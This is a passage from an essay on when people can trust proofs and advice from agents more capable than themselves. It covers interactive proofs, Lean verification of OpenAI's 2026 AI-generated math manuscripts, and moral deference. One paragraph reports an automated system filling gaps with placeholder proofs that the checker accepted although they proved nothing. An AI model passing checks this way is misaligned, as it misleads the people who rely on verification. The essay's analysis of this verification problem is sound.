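If the graphs differ in structure, only one of them matches what the prover sees, so a powerful enough prover will always be right. If they have the same structure, a relabelled copy of one looks exactly like a relabelled copy of the other. The prover can then only guess, however clever it is, and its chance of getting all 20 right is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 right answers, even a verifier who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the graphs being different should end up at about 1,000 to 1 in favour.

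The verifier doesn't have to assume that the prover is honest, but she does have to hide the result of the coin toss, since a prover who could see it would pass every time. At the end she has excellent evidence that the two graphs differ but no idea where they differ, so she can't explain the answer.

The general result is IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir proved in 1990 by building on others' work. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a prover can use a conversation of this kind to convince an efficient verifier whenever the answer is "yes", with only a tiny chance of fooling her when it is "no". PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if it takes an extremely long time. One example is working out who would win a version of chess with perfect play, on a board of any size and with a suitable limit on the number of moves. A verifier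 could therefore catch a prover who lied about the winner, even if she could never work out the winner herself.

The theorem assumes that the verifier has random numbers the prover cannot predict and does her own calculations correctly. The prover may need far more computing power than anyone will ever have. The theorem applies only to questions with an exact mathematical statement, so a verifier could not use it to find out whether a tax is fair.

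### What a computer check of a proof establishes

A written proof is easier to use than a conversation because people can check it whenever they like. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had produced. They cover 372 families of results, including solutions to hundreds of open questions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Many come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

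The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error invalidated the central argument of one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more.

A Lean check would normally catch a wrong sign. If the computer accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean follows from the axioms and any assumptions in the statement. The computer cannot check whether the Lean version means the same thing as the paper's title. Suppose someone stated Goldbach's conjecture in Lean but accidentally defined "prime" as "odd". The computer would rightly accept a one-line proof, since every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two odd numbers, but that proof would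 not help prove Goldbach's conjecture.

Real attempts have run into similar trouble. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes efforts to translate an OpenAI model's disproof of a Paul Erdős conjecture into Lean. The conjecture concerned how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. One team used an automated system, but Lean's libraries lacked some of the necessary number theory, and the system filled the gap with placeholders that the computer accepted although they proved nothing. Another team completed the translation, but only by listing the two deepest results as unproven assumptions.

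In Lean, the word "sorry" marks a missing step in a proof, and Quartz (2026) reports that ten proofs OpenAI released in August contained no "sorry". That is reassuring about the steps, but an assumption in the statement doesn't count as a missing step, so a reader still has to check the statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

The check may also not cover the argument that people read. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, someone who read the paper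 to learn why the theorem is true would be studying an argument that no computer had checked.

In late November, only about 42% of the main results in the October release had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the papers to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

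The model's successes are a poor guide to how many of its unchecked papers are sound. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems and then chose what to publish, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports. Sutherland also wants to see the problems it failed to solve. It would be even more useful to know how often the model claimed a proof that later turned out to be wrong. We could then estimate how many of the unchecked papers are sound, though the estimate would be too high if the proofs that are easiest to translate are also the most likely to be right.

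### Knowledge without understanding

A mathematician who reads the Lean statement of a theorem, satisfies herself that the definitions are right, and runs the checker can know that the theorem is true, much as she can know the temperature from a good thermometer. She may still have no idea why it is true. According to a colleague cited by Infobae, one mathematician could not understand the manuscript about one of his own favourite problems. He is like the boy whom the fire officer told about the faulty wiring, except that the officer understood the cause of the fire, whereas it is unclear whether anyone understands why the mathematical result is true.

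Park thinks it would be dangerous for universities to stop training mathematicians because machines can supply the proofs. He calls a proof a product and understanding a capacity, which people acquire only through years of training. Filming every operation ever performed would not produce a surgeon. Without that training, he argues, nobody will be left who can tell when a machine has answered the wrong question.

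One reply is that science already works by trusting other people. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites John Hardwig's point that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on other people's expertise. A biologist may use a statistical test for her whole career without reading the proof that it works, and we don't conclude from this that she knows nothing.

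But when the biologist relies on the test, some statistician does understand it, and she could ask them. Perhaps no single physicist fully understands the work on the Higgs boson, but each part of it has people who understand it. Such testimony passes on knowledge from someone who has more than the bare result. With a machine's proof there may be no such person, in which case the analogy supports the claim that readers can *know* the theorem but not the claim that anybody understands it.

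Understanding can still come later. On the day OpenAI announced the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, nine mathematicians published a companion paper that verified the argument and put it into a form other people could follow. Park uses this example to show how much depends on having trained people. It also shows that people can learn from a machine's proof, as grandmasters may have learned from AlphaZero's moves. But nine experts cannot do the same for hundreds of manuscripts in a day. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, looked at thirty papers in his field, found only seven relevant and one checked in Lean, and warned that acceptance would take time.

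Park's case is strongest on the statements of theorems. Computers can check the steps of a proof, but somebody has to decide whether a definition captures what mathematicians meant by a word, and a person who has never worked with the idea is badly placed to judge that. If so, a community that gave up on understanding proofs would in time become worse at knowing which theorems it had proved.

### Questions with no answer key

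Many questions can't be settled by checking a proof or waiting for a result, such as what people owe to those who will live in a thousand years, whether it would be right to create Walker's better philosophers, and what would be good for Ruth. An agent might know far more than we do about all of these, but nothing that happened later would show us that it was right.

Success at other things is a better reason to trust such an agent when those things overlap with the question at hand. *Local trust* points out that a weather service's excellent forecasts are no reason to listen to its views on share prices, and a record in mathematics may be just as poor a guide to ethics. But Ruth has some reason to listen to an adviser that has often predicted how people feel about a choice ten years later, though she would still have to decide how much those feelings matter.

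She could instead ask for the adviser's reasons and see whether they convince her. This works well between equals. With a much stronger arguer, it depends on whether a good case is easier to make for a true answer than for a false one. If the adviser could have convinced her equally well of the opposite, being convinced gives her no evidence that its answer is true. A second adviser of equal ability arguing the other side would help, but only if she is more likely to side with the one who is right.

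Relying on the adviser may also leave her less able to judge it. Covaci (2019) argues that repeatedly taking one's moral beliefs from others is bad to the extent that it replaces one's own deliberation, because people who don't exercise their capacity to deliberate don't develop it. A navigator who has forgotten how to use a sextant will still find out that her instruments have failed when the ship runs aground. Someone who has handed over her moral decisions for years gets no comparable evidence of error, so she could notice that the advice had become worse only by using the capacity she has neglected.
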